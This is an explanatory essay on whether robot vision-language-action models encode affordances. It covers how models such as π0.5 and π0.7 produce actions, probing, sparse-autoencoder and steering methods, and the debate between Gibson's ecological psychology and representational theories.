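# Do robot foundation models represent affordances, and can interpretability find them?

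## How robot foundation models work and how researchers read their internals

A robot foundation model is a single large neural network that controls a robot across many tasks, and often across several kinds of robot. Many current ones are vision-language-action models (VLAs), which turn camera images and an instruction in ordinary language into motor commands. *Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotics* (Kawaharazuka, Oh and colleagues, 2025) reserves the term VLA for systems that generate the commands directly, and excludes those in which a network only selects from a set of predefined skills. *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom* (Lee, 2026) dates the turning point to July 2023, when Google announced RT-2, a language model with image input that the company had trained to output robot actions.

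Suppose someone tells a robot arm with a two-fingered gripper to pick up a full mug of coffee whose handle points away from the arm. The gripper could close on the rim, reach round to the handle, or knock the mug over. These are affordances, the actions that a thing or place makes possible for a particular body. A human hand would have a different set. If the arm lifts the mug, did the network controlling it compute anything that corresponds to those possibilities? If so, could an engineer find it in the network's internals in time to stop the arm from spilling the coffee?

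Views on whether robot foundation models represent affordances fall into roughly four groups. On the ecological view, an affordance is a relation between a body and its surroundings, so searching only inside the network will miss at least half of it. The representational view holds that a network can encode what its actions would do, and that researchers can decode this. Sceptics think that present models mostly replay learned movements towards the places where objects stood during training. The engineering view is that developers should train the model to output affordances explicitly, so that people can check them.

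### One control step

Physical Intelligence's π0.7 model is a good example because the company published an unusually full description of it in April 2026 (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026, *π0.7*). The model takes in images from up to four cameras (one at the front, one on each wrist, and sometimes one at the rear), with up to six frames of history from each. It also takes in a text instruction and the joint state, which is the current positions of the robot's joints. Encoders turn these inputs into tokens, which are slots in a sequence that each hold a long list of numbers. The tokens pass through the backbone, the pretrained vision-language part of the model, which has about four billion parameters. Each layer of the backbone recomputes every token's numbers using the other tokens.

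A smaller network of 860 million parameters, the action expert, reads from the backbone and produces an action chunk, which here is the next 50 motor commands. Most of the company's robots take 50 commands a second, so one chunk covers one second of movement. The robot executes only the first 15 or 25 commands, which takes 0.3 or 0.5 seconds, before a new chunk based on newer images replaces the rest. Other set-ups use shorter chunks. In *Δ Flow Matching for Robot Foundation Models* (2026), the older π0.5 model produces ten commands at a time and replans after five.

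*π0.5* (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2025) describes simple controllers that push each joint towards the position commanded in the chunk, with no additional trajectory planning or collision detection. Any computation about whether the gripper fits the handle therefore has to happen inside the network.

Engineers can read some of what the robot is about to do without any special method. The action chunk is a list of commands, so an engineer could plot where it sends the gripper. But the chunk covers only about the next second, and it does not indicate which object the movement is for or what the result will be. π0.5 also produces a short line of text before it moves, such as "pick up the plate", and generates the movement from that line rather than from the overall instruction. The text covers a longer stretch of behaviour than the chunk but does not specify how the gripper will carry it out.

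Developers train these models mostly by imitation. People operate robots by remote control, and training adjusts the network to make the recorded commands more probable, given the images and the instruction. π0.7 also learns from failed attempts, labeled for quality and mistakes. The training objective does not explicitly include affordances. If a VLA encodes them anyway, it is probably because doing so helped predict what the human operators did, or because the backbone had learned something similar from its earlier training on images and text.

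### Action tokens and flow matching

VLAs differ in how they produce movement. OpenVLA, an open model from 2024, outputs actions much as a language model outputs words. According to Kawaharazuka and colleagues, its two image encoders, DINOv2 and SigLIP, feed a seven-billion-parameter language model, Llama 2. The model predicts action tokens one after another, and software decodes them into robot commands. Each token stands for a small range of values, so the commands vary in steps rather than continuously.

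π0.5 generates continuous motion by flow matching. During training, the developers mix a recorded action chunk with random noise in varying proportions, and the action expert learns the direction that leads from the noise to the recorded chunk. In operation, the expert starts from pure noise and takes a few small steps along the direction it predicts at each point, which leaves it with a usable chunk. The original π0 model used ten such steps, each a tenth of the way, as Black, Brown and colleagues (2024), in *π0*, explain; π0.7 needs five.

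Flow matching helps when several different movements would be right. The gripper can take the mug by the rim or by the handle, and a network that predicted the average of the two grasps would close its fingers somewhere in between. With flow matching, different random starting points can lead to different complete grasps. The choice between rim and handle may therefore depend partly on noise that enters only in the action expert, in which case researchers couldn't fully predict the robot's next move from the backbone alone.

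The two designs also differ in where researchers can look for information about the action. Buurmeijer, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026) point out in *Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models* that the action in OpenVLA depends only on the final layer's output, whereas the action expert in π0.5 also draws on the backbone's intermediate layers. In π0.7, the training signal from the action expert does not flow back into the backbone, which learns about movement separately by predicting a tokenised version of the same actions. The expert could therefore represent fine details of a grasp that the backbone does not.

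### The leading models and the open ones

Google DeepMind released Gemini Robotics 2.5 on 10 November 2026, and *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) calls it the company's most capable VLA. In a task close to the coffee example, taking down a hanging cup and putting it on a table, the success rate rose from 29% with an earlier baseline model to 75%, according to company figures reported in *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (智东西, 2026). A day earlier, NVIDIA introduced GR00T 2, which it calls a world action model because the design is meant to anticipate how actions will change the surroundings. *Practice Makes Precise* (Docca, 2026) places it among the top three models on four robot benchmarks. Physical Intelligence's newest named model is π0.7, and the company has offered its latest models through a hosted service since October 2026, as announced in *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (Physical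 Intelligence, 2026).

Most interpretability work concerns older models than these. Reading activations requires access to the network, which a hosted service that returns motor commands does not provide. So researchers have mainly studied models that anyone can download, such as OpenVLA, π0 and π0.5. These can be much less capable than the leading models. NVIDIA listed π0 in twentieth place in a 2026 ranking on RoboLab, a simulation benchmark. A finding about how π0 works may not hold for Gemini Robotics 2.5. GR00T 2 is an exception among the leading models because NVIDIA has released it as an open model.

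### What a probe can read

Interpretability research tries to explain a network's behaviour from its internals. It uses activations, which are the numbers that the layers compute while processing an input. A linear probe predicts a chosen quantity from these activations by multiplying each one by a weight, then adding up the products and a constant. To fit the weights, researchers collect activations from many inputs, along with the correct value of the quantity for each, and choose the weights that give the smallest error.

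An invented layer with two activations, *x*₁ and *x*₂, is small enough to work through by hand. To find out if the layer encodes whether the mug is full, a researcher records four scenes and labels full mugs +1 and empty mugs −1.

| Scene | *x*₁ | *x*₂ | Mug | Probe: *x*₁ + *x*₂ − 4 | Arm moves sideways: 10 × (*x*₁ − *x*₂) cm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 2 | full | +1 | 10 cm |
| B | 4 | 1 | full | +1 | 30 cm |
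| C | 2 | 1 | empty | −1 | 10 cm |
| D | 3 | 0 | empty | −1 | 30 cm |

Two weights of 1 and a constant of −4 reproduce all four answers exactly. For a new scene with activations 3.5 and 2, the probe gives 3.5 + 2 − 4 = 1.5, which is positive, so it predicts a full mug. If the probe keeps classifying new scenes correctly, the researcher can reasonably conclude that the layer contains information about whether the mug is full.

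The last column gives the rest of this invented network, which uses only the difference between the two activations. The arm makes the same movement in scenes A and C, although one mug is full and the other is empty. The same is true of B and D. Fullness therefore has no effect on the arm's behaviour, even though the probe always reads it correctly from the layer.

Large networks so often contain information they don't use that this worry applies to every probing result. A probe may also detect something correlated with its target. If every graspable object in the training scenes stood close to the arm, a probe for "graspable" could actually be detecting "near". A probe may also just recover one of the model's inputs. π0.7 receives the joint state, so decoding joint positions from an early layer shows little about what the model computes. A failed probe is hard to interpret too, because the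 layer may encode the quantity in a form that no weighted sum can extract. Preparing the data can also destroy the relevant information. Buurmeijer and colleagues average the activations over all tokens before fitting their probes, assuming that most of this information survives.

Linear probing also requires labels, which Lin, Basu and colleagues (2025) call its main drawback in *A Survey on Mechanistic Interpretability for Multi-Modal Foundation Models*. This drawback is worse for affordances than for most properties, because someone has to establish, scene by scene, what a particular gripper could do with an object such as a mug, including actions it never tried.

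### Sparse autoencoders, steering and injection

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network, trained without labels, that splits activations into many features, only a few of them active at once, and rebuilds the original activations from those few. In *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026) train SAEs with four or eight times as many features as there are activations, with only 64 active at a time. Researchers then look at when each feature is active and name it. This can reveal things that nobody thought to probe for. The names are still human interpretations, and as with probes, they can confuse things that tend to occur together. A feature that is active whenever the gripper nears a mug might respond to the mug, or to the part of the table where mugs usually stand.

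Probes and SAEs only read activations, so researchers have to change something in the network to find out whether it uses what they find. Steering means changing activations while the model runs in order to change its behaviour. Buurmeijer and colleagues steer by computing the smallest change to the activations that moves a probe's output to a target. If the output is *r*, the target is *t* and the probe's weights form the vector *w*, the change is (*t* − *r*)*w* / ‖*w*‖², where ‖*w*‖² is the sum of the squared weights. In scene A above, moving the output from +1 to −1 takes −2 × (1, 1) / 2, or −1 for each activation. That turns the activations of scene A into those of scene C. The probe now indicates an empty mug, but the arm still moves 10 cm. This is why Buurmeijer and colleagues treat reading a feature and controlling it as independent properties.

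When steering changes a real robot's behaviour in the expected direction, the edited activations causally affect that behaviour. But the network may not normally use them that way. Strong steering can produce combinations of activations that no real scene would produce, and the robot's reaction to those is poor evidence of how it ordinarily works.

In activation injection, researchers record the activations during one attempt at a task, then run a second attempt and overwrite its activations with the recorded ones at every time step. Suppose the mug is on the left in the recorded scene and on the right in the second. If the arm goes right, the injected activations probably encoded something like "the mug", which the model combined with the new image. If it goes left and closes on nothing, they probably encoded a movement to a place. The experiment can separate these two explanations, which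 a probe would confuse because the mug and its usual place always occur together in the training data. Because injection overwrites many activations at once, it doesn't identify which ones made the difference, so Grant, Zhao and Wang then use SAEs and probes to narrow down the location.

### Why the tests need complete attempts

A robot's actions change what its cameras record next. An intervention may shift one chunk of actions by a centimetre, and half a second later the model computes a new chunk from new images. The shift may then disappear, or it may grow until the gripper misses the handle. Researchers can't tell which will happen from a single pass through the network. Grant and colleagues therefore treat rollouts (complete attempts at a task) as the ground truth for claims about mechanism. They count a feature as part of the mechanism only if intervening on it has the expected effect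 in rollouts.

One of their checks shows how misleading offline metrics can be. They averaged the activations of π0.5 over the 50 positions of the action chunk, trained SAEs on the averages, and put the reconstructions back into the running model. The reconstructions explained more than 95% of the variance, which would normally be considered excellent. But task success fell from 89.9% to 3.3%, because averaging had removed the differences between approaching an object, handling it and finishing the task.

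Most of these rollouts take place in LIBERO, a benchmark with 40 tasks in four suites, in which a simulated arm does things like putting a can of soup into a basket. The simulator automatically checks whether the arm has completed the task. Researchers usually fine-tune a model on LIBERO demonstrations before they test it there, and several VLAs then succeed more than 90% of the time. A high score is weak evidence about how a model works, because an arm that repeats the demonstrated movement will also succeed if the soup is where it was in the demonstrations.

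DROID is a real robot platform built around a single Franka arm, and the name also refers to a dataset of recordings from such arms. Several laboratories have the same set-up, so they can compare models under similar conditions. In *RoboArena*, Atreya and colleagues used DROID at seven academic institutions to rank seven models by direct comparison, over more than 600 pairs of real attempts. Grant and colleagues ran over 420,000 rollouts, nearly all in simulation. Evidence from physical arms is much scarcer than evidence from simulation, and it usually covers fewer tasks.

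## The ecological view: affordances lie between body and world

The American psychologist James J. Gibson coined the word "affordance" and gave his fullest account of it in 1979, in a book on visual perception. He thought that animals see directly what they can do. Most theories of vision at the time held that the brain starts from the flat image on the retina, works out which objects are present, and then works out what the animal can do with them. *The Theory of Affordances*, a chapter of the book, suggests that the layout of surfaces may constitute what they afford, in which case "to perceive them is to perceive what they afford".

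The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science illustrates the idea with an ant that comes across a glob of honey. To infer that it can eat the honey, the ant would have to identify the honey and remember that honey contains sugar and that it can eat sugar. The ant doesn't need these steps or the inference if it directly perceives the honey as edible.

Mace, an ecological psychologist, explains "direct" perception as perception without images or representations in between. An animal runs on the ground, not on a picture of the ground, and ecological psychologists think that it sees the ground in the same sense. They accept that eyes and brains are busy while this happens, but deny that the animal perceives an internal stand-in and then draws conclusions about the world from it.

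This can only work if the light reaching the eye contains enough information. Gibson argued that it does, particularly when the animal moves. Someone who can't tell whether a dark patch on the floor is a hole or a stain can lean to one side. Only if the patch is a hole will its edge cover and uncover parts of what lies below. Animals therefore gather visual information over time, and a single still image is a poor model of the information available to them.

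The psychologist David Lee found that an observer approaching an object can get the time until contact from the object's visual angle and how fast that angle grows. An object of width *W* at distance *D* fills a visual angle θ of about *W*/*D*. If the observer approaches at a steady speed *v*, the angle grows at a rate of about *Wv*/*D*². Dividing the angle by its rate of growth cancels the width and leaves *D*/*v*, the time until contact. Suppose a camera on a robot's wrist moves at 20 cm per second towards a mug that is 8 cm wide and 40 cm away. The mug fills 0.2 radians and the angle grows by 0.1 radians per second, so contact is two seconds away. The robot doesn't have to estimate the size, distance or speed separately. Ecological psychologists say that such a pattern specifies a fact about the environment, because under the relevant conditions the two always occur together.

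### Warren's stairs

William Warren's 1984 experiments were the first published specifically on affordances. He showed people of different leg lengths stairs whose risers (the vertical part of each step) varied systematically in height, and asked whether they could climb them. A biomechanical model of the legs predicted the riser height at which stairs would become unclimbable.

The University of Oklahoma Health Sciences Center's *Climbability* reports that people judged stairs climbable up to a riser height of 88% of their leg length, which Warren calculated by subtracting sitting height from standing height. Someone with 75 cm legs would thus have a limit of 66 cm, and someone with 95 cm legs a limit of about 84 cm, so a 75 cm riser would look climbable only to the second person. Their limits differ in centimetres but are the same proportion of leg length.

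Warren also measured the energy people used to climb stairs with different riser heights. The height that required the least energy predicted which height they preferred by sight. People could apparently see how well a stair suited them, as well as whether they could climb it.

These results are good evidence that people perceive stairs in relation to their own bodies, but much weaker evidence that the perception is direct. People would give the same answers if their brains estimated riser height and leg length and divided one by the other. Later work makes it unlikely that people judge what they can climb by a fixed, memorised limit. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science reports that people quickly adjust their judgements when their ability to act changes, and that even young children can correctly perceive what other people are able to do.

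Researchers call the boundary between possible and impossible actions the critical point, but Franchak and Adolph (2014) complain that its formal definitions vary so much that studies are hard to compare. Some researchers use the highest or lowest value at which the action still succeeds, such as the smallest doorway that a person can get through. Researchers who study robots face the same problem. If a gripper picks up a wide mug in six attempts out of ten, they have to decide whether the mug counts as graspable before they can test whether a network encodes its graspability.

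### Does the affordance belong to the stair?

Gibson never settled what kind of thing an affordance is. Borowiecki (2025) points out in *Neural Mechanisms of Organism-Dependent Affordances* that, within one chapter, Gibson describes affordances as something the environment offers and also says an affordance is neither objective nor subjective, "or it is both if you like". His followers developed the idea in two directions.

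The psychologist Michael Turvey and three colleagues proposed in 1981 that affordances are dispositions, like the fragility of glass. An intact pane is fragile because it would break if something struck it sharply. Dispositions come in pairs, since salt can dissolve only if some liquid can dissolve it. Turvey and colleagues coined the word "effectivity" for the animal's half of the pair, such as a person's ability to climb a climbable stair. They held that a thing affords an activity for an animal if and only if certain properties of the thing complement certain properties of the animal. A crevice affords crawling into for a lizard, for example, if its width suits the lizard's. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, this has been the standard view since 1981 and underlies most of the experiments.

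On the relational account, an affordance belongs to the stair and the climber together. In *Affordances as Properties of the Animal-Environment System*, Stoffregen (2003) argues that grounding affordances in dispositions of the environment causes trouble for direct perception. This is presumably because a climber who perceives only a property of the stair must still take account of their own legs, and combining the two begins to look like inference. Stoffregen therefore treats the affordance as a property of the animal-environment system. Anthony Chemero, also in 2003, described affordances as relations between features of the environment and what an animal is able to do.

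An apple in front of someone who has just eaten is a hard case for both accounts. Gibson's followers want to say that it still affords eating, because affordances don't depend on appetite. But salt dissolves when it meets water, and here an edible apple has met a person able to eat it, yet the person doesn't eat it. A defender of dispositions can reply that the conditions aren't right, because the person has no wish to eat. That seems acceptable as long as the wish isn't part of the effectivity. Turvey and colleagues describe an effectivity as, roughly, a goal-directed act. If the goal is part of it, the sated person lacks the effectivity, and the apple stops affording eating until the person is hungry again.

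Stoffregen's definition handles the apple more neatly. The affordance exists in the system of person and apple, and eating happens when an intention is added. But Borowiecki quotes Alex Kirlik's complaint that the definition has no substantial link to the idea of an opportunity for action, which was the point of the concept of affordances.

The other difference is in how the two accounts describe an infant learning to climb a stair. Both imply that the stair at first affords climbing to adults but not to the infant. On the dispositional account, the child later gains an effectivity that matches what the stair was like all along. On the relational account, a new affordance comes into existence, although the stair hasn't changed. No experiment on climbing could distinguish these descriptions, and Chemero and Turvey have themselves argued that the two accounts are consistent.

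Choosing between dispositions and relations affects how a researcher might label data for a probe. A researcher who treats affordances as dispositions could describe a mug on its own, as graspable by any gripper that opens to at least 8 cm. One who treats them as relations would label each pairing of a mug and a gripper. Both approaches are more demanding than marking the mug "graspable" without mentioning a body.

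Researchers still disagree about how to define affordances. *Perceiving Potentiality* defends a dispositional account with tools from contemporary metaphysics, while van Dijk (2021) treats affordances as processes in which the material world invites animals to participate. Borowiecki finds general agreement only that affordances depend on the organism and relate to action. This is enough to rule out many experiments as tests for affordances, including any that vary the objects but never the body.

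### Affordances and invitations

A chair affords sitting, but it also affords crawling under, and a phone affords throwing. A typical situation contains thousands of affordances, and people notice very few. Some ecological psychologists therefore distinguish affordances from invitations, which are the currently relevant affordances that an agent notices as possible actions. An apple on the table affords eating both before and after lunch, but it probably invites eating only before lunch.

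Invitations resemble an older idea from Gestalt psychology, the "demand character" of an object, meaning a felt pull to act on it. Gibson started from this idea but removed the felt pull. For him, an affordance was a feature of the environment that stays the same whatever the perceiver needs. The designer Donald Norman later used "affordance" for a kind of mental representation, which is closer to the Gestalt idea, and much confusion has followed.

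For a robot, this distinction matters more than the one between dispositions and relations. VLAs learn to imitate human operators, who did only a tiny part of what their robots could have done. The mug affords being knocked over, for example, but few operators knock over mugs on purpose. Training therefore puts some pressure on a network to encode the grasp that suits the current instruction, and much less pressure to encode the gripper's other possible actions. If a probe decodes "graspable" from the network when the robot is about to grasp, it may have found something closer to an invitation than to an affordance.

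One way to separate them is to keep the scene fixed and change the instruction. Told to wipe the table instead of picking up the mug, the robot still has a mug in front of it that its gripper could close on. A signal for the affordance should survive the new instruction, and a signal for the invitation should fade. (The comparison with invitations is loose, since nobody needs to suppose that a VLA notices anything in the sense that a person does.)

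### Fodor and Pylyshyn's objection

The best-known attack on direct perception is *How direct is visual perception?* (1981), by the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn. They accept that some perception must be direct, because inferences need premises and the first premises can't themselves be inferred. But they object that Gibson sets no limit on what an animal can pick up directly, and that without a limit the theory is empty.

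Saying that people perceive that something is a shoe by picking up the property of being a shoe explains nothing, because the same kind of explanation is available for anything that anyone can perceive. For example, the art historian Bernard Berenson could tell a genuine Leonardo by looking, and one could say that he picked up the property of having been painted by Leonardo.

Fodor and Pylyshyn then look for a limit on what animals can perceive directly. The most promising one allows only properties that laws connect with the structure of light. This excludes the property of being a Leonardo, since no law of optics depends on who painted a picture. But it seems to exclude most affordances too. Fodor and Pylyshyn doubt that any law connects being edible with the structure of light. Edible things often share a colour or a texture, and laws may well connect those with light, but then the animal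 picks up the colour and infers that the thing is edible, and Gibson wanted to avoid inference.

As Fodor and Pylyshyn read Gibson, light contains information about a scene only in the sense that the two are correlated, so the scene contains just as much information about the light. Breaking the correlation shows which of the two perception depends on. People see objects when a hologram supplies the light without the objects, and they see nothing when the lamp is off, though the objects are still there. So vision responds to light, and the animal has to get from facts about the light to facts about the scene. To do this it has to use the correlation, and the only proposal Fodor and Pylyshyn know of is that the animal represents the correlation and reasons from it.

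Errors are also hard to explain if perception is direct. A bird may fly into a window that a person recognises as glass, even though both receive much the same light. On the inferential theory, the person recognises the glass because they know more about windows. A defender of direct perception can say that the bird failed to pick up the relevant information, but then has to explain why the person succeeded with much the same light.

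### The reply of Turvey and colleagues

Turvey and colleagues published their reply in the same journal that year. They accept the demand for a limit and meet it by using the word "perception" only for relations governed by laws. Recognising a shoe as a shoe then falls outside the theory. "Shoe" doesn't name an affordance, although a shoe may afford several things, such as grasping. They don't deny that people make inferences, but they want to keep these separate from the perception that guides walking, reaching and climbing.

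Turvey and colleagues argue that there are laws about affordances. Their main example is the marsh periwinkle, a snail that lives among plants on tidal shores. When the tide comes in, the snail climbs the nearest stem. When the tide is out, it moves around among the stems, so the same stem can be something to climb or an obstacle. They argue that laws connect properties, and that two properties of one stem can correspond to two different properties of the light. They take their opponents to assume that laws connect only sets of objects with sets of light patterns. If that were so, the light from stems couldn't specify "climbable" as opposed to "in the way", because the same stems belong to both sets.

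The argument links a physical property of the stem, *o*, to being climbable in the snail's world. Their educated guess is that *o* is an upright opaque surface above a certain height and within a certain range of apparent widths, all on the scale of a snail. The laws of optics link *o* to a property of the light, *e*. If *e* guarantees *o*, and *o* guarantees that the snail can climb the stem, then *e* also guarantees that the snail can climb it. A snail sensitive to *e* would therefore need no further premises to perceive that it can climb the stem.

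They also turn the objection back on their critics. A system that infers "climbable" from facts about light must already have the concept of something climbable and a way to choose which facts about the light to reason from. If it acquired these by inference, that inference also needed concepts and premises, and so on without end. Turvey and colleagues call this a "loan of intelligence", meaning that the theory assumes intelligence that science can't then explain.

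The reply answers the charge of emptiness only where someone can identify *e* and *o*. Lee's time to contact meets that standard. An educated guess about a snail doesn't yet, and for many affordances it is hard to see what the optical property would be. An opaque mug with a lid reflects the same light whether it is full or empty, so vision alone can't tell a robot how carefully to tilt it. An ecological psychologist would sensibly recommend lifting it slightly to feel the weight, but that means accepting that the light was insufficient.

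The laws also hold only in the animal's normal surroundings. An experimenter could presumably break the snail's law with a painted plastic rod. Fodor and Pylyshyn consider such illusions essential evidence about how perception works. Favela and Chemero, defending direct perception more recently, answer that the supposed problem of illusion disappears once one considers how a creature continues to perceive and act in its surroundings. This answer works best for errors that a second look or a touch would correct. A bird that flies into a window at full speed has no time to correct its error, and a robot that is already tipping a full mug may not have time either. More than forty years after Fodor and Pylyshyn wrote, Borowiecki still considers the choice between direct perception and representation an open question.

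### Resonance

Gibson thought that perceptual systems "resonate" to information instead of building representations, much as a tuning fork begins to sound when another fork of the same pitch sounds nearby. The fork responds to that frequency because of how it is built, without inferring anything, and Gibson thought that evolution and experience had tuned animals to respond to patterns in light. Fodor and Pylyshyn called this metaphor "whistling in the dark" because they found so little detail behind it.

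The philosopher Vicente Raja has since tried to turn resonance into a theory. In 2018 he argued that ecological psychology needs an account of the nervous system, and proposed that resonance occurs when activity inside the animal follows the same variable that governs its interaction with the environment. If a bird times its landing by the ratio of visual angle to its rate of growth, that ratio should also appear in the changing activity of the bird's neurons. This claim can be tested, and it gives ecological psychologists a reason to study the nervous system.

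It also brings them close to their opponents. A neuroscientist who found neurons whose activity tracked time to contact would probably say the neurons represented it. Raja's side would answer that the activity is one part of a loop running through the body and the world, and that no other part of the brain uses it as a substitute for the world. This is a real disagreement, but both sides would be interpreting the same recordings.

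### What this implies for a robot's network

Turvey and colleagues criticised the computer vision programs of the 1970s. These programs could describe arrangements of blocks because their designers had chosen a vocabulary suited to blocks in advance, so humans had done the hardest part of the problem. The criticism applies less well to a VLA, which learns its own features from images. People still choose the cameras, the action format and the demonstrations, but they don't give the network a list of properties to look for.

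A stronger ecological argument concerns the robot's body. A robot whose gripper opens to 9 cm can grasp an 8 cm wide mug around its sides. If someone swaps the gripper for one that opens to only 6 cm, the robot can no longer grasp the mug that way. But if neither the cameras nor the joint readings register the swap, the network receives the same inputs and, given the same random noise, computes the same activations in every layer. Any probe of those activations will give the same result for both grippers, so it must be wrong for one of them. Since the affordance changed while the activations stayed the same, it can't be located in the activations.

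This argument is sound, but it doesn't rule out finding information about an affordance in a network, which is what most researchers who probe networks are looking for. A network can contain that information whenever its inputs do. For instance, if a wrist camera's image shows both fingers and the mug, it contains the gap between the fingers and the width of the mug. When the two are at the same distance from the camera, the ratio of their widths in the image equals the ratio of their real widths. The mug fits if it is narrower than the gap, so this ratio specifies whether the gripper can close around it, without any measurement in centimetres. Riser height divided by leg length similarly specifies whether a person can climb a stair.

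An ecological psychologist could therefore accept the more modest question of whether the network is attuned to the information that specifies what its robot can do. A researcher would first have to identify a candidate for this information, such as the finger-gap ratio, and check that it predicts successful grasps. They would then vary the sizes of the mug and the gripper together, keeping the ratio constant, and afterward vary the ratio while keeping the mug the same. Activations and movements that follow the ratio through both changes would be evidence of attunement. A probe trained on one gripper can't provide this evidence, because when the gap is constant, the ratio rises and falls with the width of the mug.

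The same experiment could bear on the old dispute about inference. If the layers contained the width of the mug and the width of the gap separately, and a later layer combined them into a ratio, the process would look more like the inference Fodor and Pylyshyn describe. If the ratio appeared without the separate widths, the process would be closer to resonance. Researchers can look for this difference in an open VLA because they can record all of its activations, whereas they can't record every neuron in a climbing human.

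The ecological view also affects what counts as the system under study. For ecological psychologists, perception includes the movement that produces the next view, so a network processing one stored image doesn't perceive. A robot in the middle of a rollout is closer to a perceiver in this sense, but new images can't correct an action chunk that is already in progress. If the mug begins to slip just after a chunk starts, the camera may capture the slip well before that information can affect the arm.

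Finally, attunement depends on the surroundings in which it developed, so Fodor and Pylyshyn's distinction between laws and accidental correlations matters here. The relation between the finger gap and the mug will hold in any kitchen, but a link between the mug and its usual place in the demonstrations breaks when someone moves the mug.

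## The representational view: a model can encode what an action would do

On the representational view, an affordance lies in the fit between, say, a mug and a robot's gripper, and the robot's network may also contain something that represents this fit, correctly or incorrectly. Swapping the gripper can remove the affordance while every activation in the network stays the same. Any representation of the fit would then be wrong, just as an unchanged road map is wrong after a bridge collapses.

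Liao and Holz (2025), in *Redefining Affordance via Computational Rationality*, build a theory of human perception on this division. They call an action that is physically feasible for someone an external affordance, and the person's own estimate of it an internal affordance. The estimate consists of confidence that the action would succeed and predicted utility (how much the outcome would be worth). A bird that flies into a window has an internal affordance without an external one, while someone who doesn't notice that a wall panel is a door has an external affordance without an internal one. They support the theory with thought experiments, which show that the division is coherent but not that brains work this way.

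They propose two ways of forming an internal affordance. People can recognise that a mug looks like things they have grasped before, or they can imagine a movement, such as squeezing through a narrow doorway, and predict the result. Imagining the movement requires a world model, which Taniguchi, Murata and colleagues (2023), in *World Models and Predictive Coding for Cognitive and Developmental Robotics*, define as an internal model of how the world evolves and responds to the agent's actions. A VLA that learned by imitation could handle many tasks by recognition alone.

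### Representations for action

In Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument, representations serve as premises for reasoning, but an agent may need something much simpler. The philosopher Andy Clark suggested in 1997 that brains use action-oriented representations. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Body Language* describes these as temporary maps of the surroundings, centred on the agent and expressed as movements, whose content depends entirely on the current action. For a robot about to pick up a mug, such a map might amount to "close the fingers here, from this angle", without separately recording the mug's width, colour or name.

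But if the content depends entirely on the current action, the map leaves out everything else the robot could do, which would make it closer to an invitation than to an affordance. For example, it might encode the rim grasp the arm is about to make and nothing about the handle.

Millikan (1995), in *Pushmi-Pullyu Representations*, allows for several possible actions at once. Her first example is a grocery list, which can direct someone to buy things or describe what they have bought. If the list and the bag don't match, the mistake is in the bag when the list is used for shopping, and in the list when it is used as an inventory. Millikan argues that some representations describe and direct at the same time, and names them after the two-headed animal in the Doctor Dolittle stories. For example, a hen's food call brings the chicks over, and it does them good only if the food is there. The chicks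 don't have to form a belief about food, combine it with a desire to eat and conclude that they should run.

Millikan suggests that perceiving affordances works similarly, while acknowledging that Gibson didn't favour speculation about inner representations. Someone who sees the layout of a room represents how things are arranged, and also paths to walk on and angles from which to grasp things. She counts these possible actions as directive content, because there is no point in representing what an animal can do unless the representation sometimes leads the animal to do it.

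A theory of representation also has to explain how a representation can be wrong, which Millikan does through functions. The function of a type of thing is, roughly, what past instances did that explains why the type survived. The eyeblink reflex has the function of keeping things out of the eye, even though most blinks may keep nothing out. Similarly, a hen's food call is false when there is no food, because such calls survived thanks to the occasions when there was food.

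In a VLA, training could play the role of evolution. Suppose a pattern of activations survived training because it led the gripper to close around mugs that fitted between its fingers. On a theory like Millikan's, the pattern could mean "fits this gripper", even if it only ever tracked the width of the mug. With a narrower gripper, the same pattern would be false of mugs that no longer fit. The model would then be misrepresenting those mugs, so the gripper swap would not be an argument against representation.

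This may make representation too easy to find. In *Teleosemantics and Pushmi-Pullyu Representations*, Artiga argues that if teleosemantic theories treat simple representations as both descriptive and directive, they must treat all representations that way. A state that encodes "mug" would then be as directive as one that encodes "graspable", and Millikan's pushmi-pullyu category couldn't help a researcher tell them apart in a network.

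### Affordances as pairs of states and actions

Engineers need a definition that they can compute. Khetarpal, Ahmed and colleagues (2020), in *What can I do here?*, provide one for reinforcement learning, in which agents learn from rewards. If an agent takes action *a* in state *s*, then *P*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) is the probability that the world ends up in state *s*′. Each action also has an intent, *I*, which gives the probabilities that the action should produce. The distance between what should happen and what would happen is

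*d* = ½ Σ |*I*(*s*′) − *P*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*)|

where the sum runs over all possible next states. It is 0 if the two sets of probabilities agree completely, and 1 if they don't overlap at all. The affordance is the set of all state-action pairs for which *d* is no greater than a chosen tolerance, ε.

Take the full mug with its handle pointing away from the arm, and a gripper that opens to 9 cm. The intent of each grasp is that the gripper certainly ends up holding the mug with all the coffee in it. With invented probabilities, three grasps might compare like this:

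| Grasp | Held, nothing spilled | Held, some spilled | Not held | Distance *d* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rim | 0.90 | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.10 |
| Sides | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| Handle | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.45 |

For the rim grasp, *d* is ½ × (|1 − 0.90| + |0 − 0.06| + |0 − 0.04|) = 0.10. Whenever the intent is a single certain outcome, *d* equals one minus the probability of that outcome. With a tolerance of 0.2, the mug affords the rim and side grasps but not the handle grasp. With 0.5 it affords all three, and with 0.05 none. Researchers have to choose the tolerance themselves, and in doing so they state how reliable a grasp must be to count as afforded.

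The answer also depends on the intent. If spilling doesn't matter, the first two outcomes merge into one, and the distances fall to 0.04, 0.10 and 0.15. The handle grasp is now within the tolerance of 0.2, although the mug and the arm haven't changed. So a researcher labeling scenes for a probe has to specify the intended outcome as well as the object and the body.

The definition accounts for the body through *P* rather than a separate symbol, because what happens after a command depends on the arm and gripper that carry it out. With the 6 cm gripper, the side grasp's probability of success drops to 0 and its distance rises to 1. The rim grasp may be unaffected.

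An intent needn't be something the agent currently wants. Khetarpal and colleagues point out that a coffee machine affords making coffee even to an agent that is about to go to sleep. They treat wanting coffee as part of the reward, which they keep separate from intent. Their definition therefore agrees with Gibson's followers about the apple.

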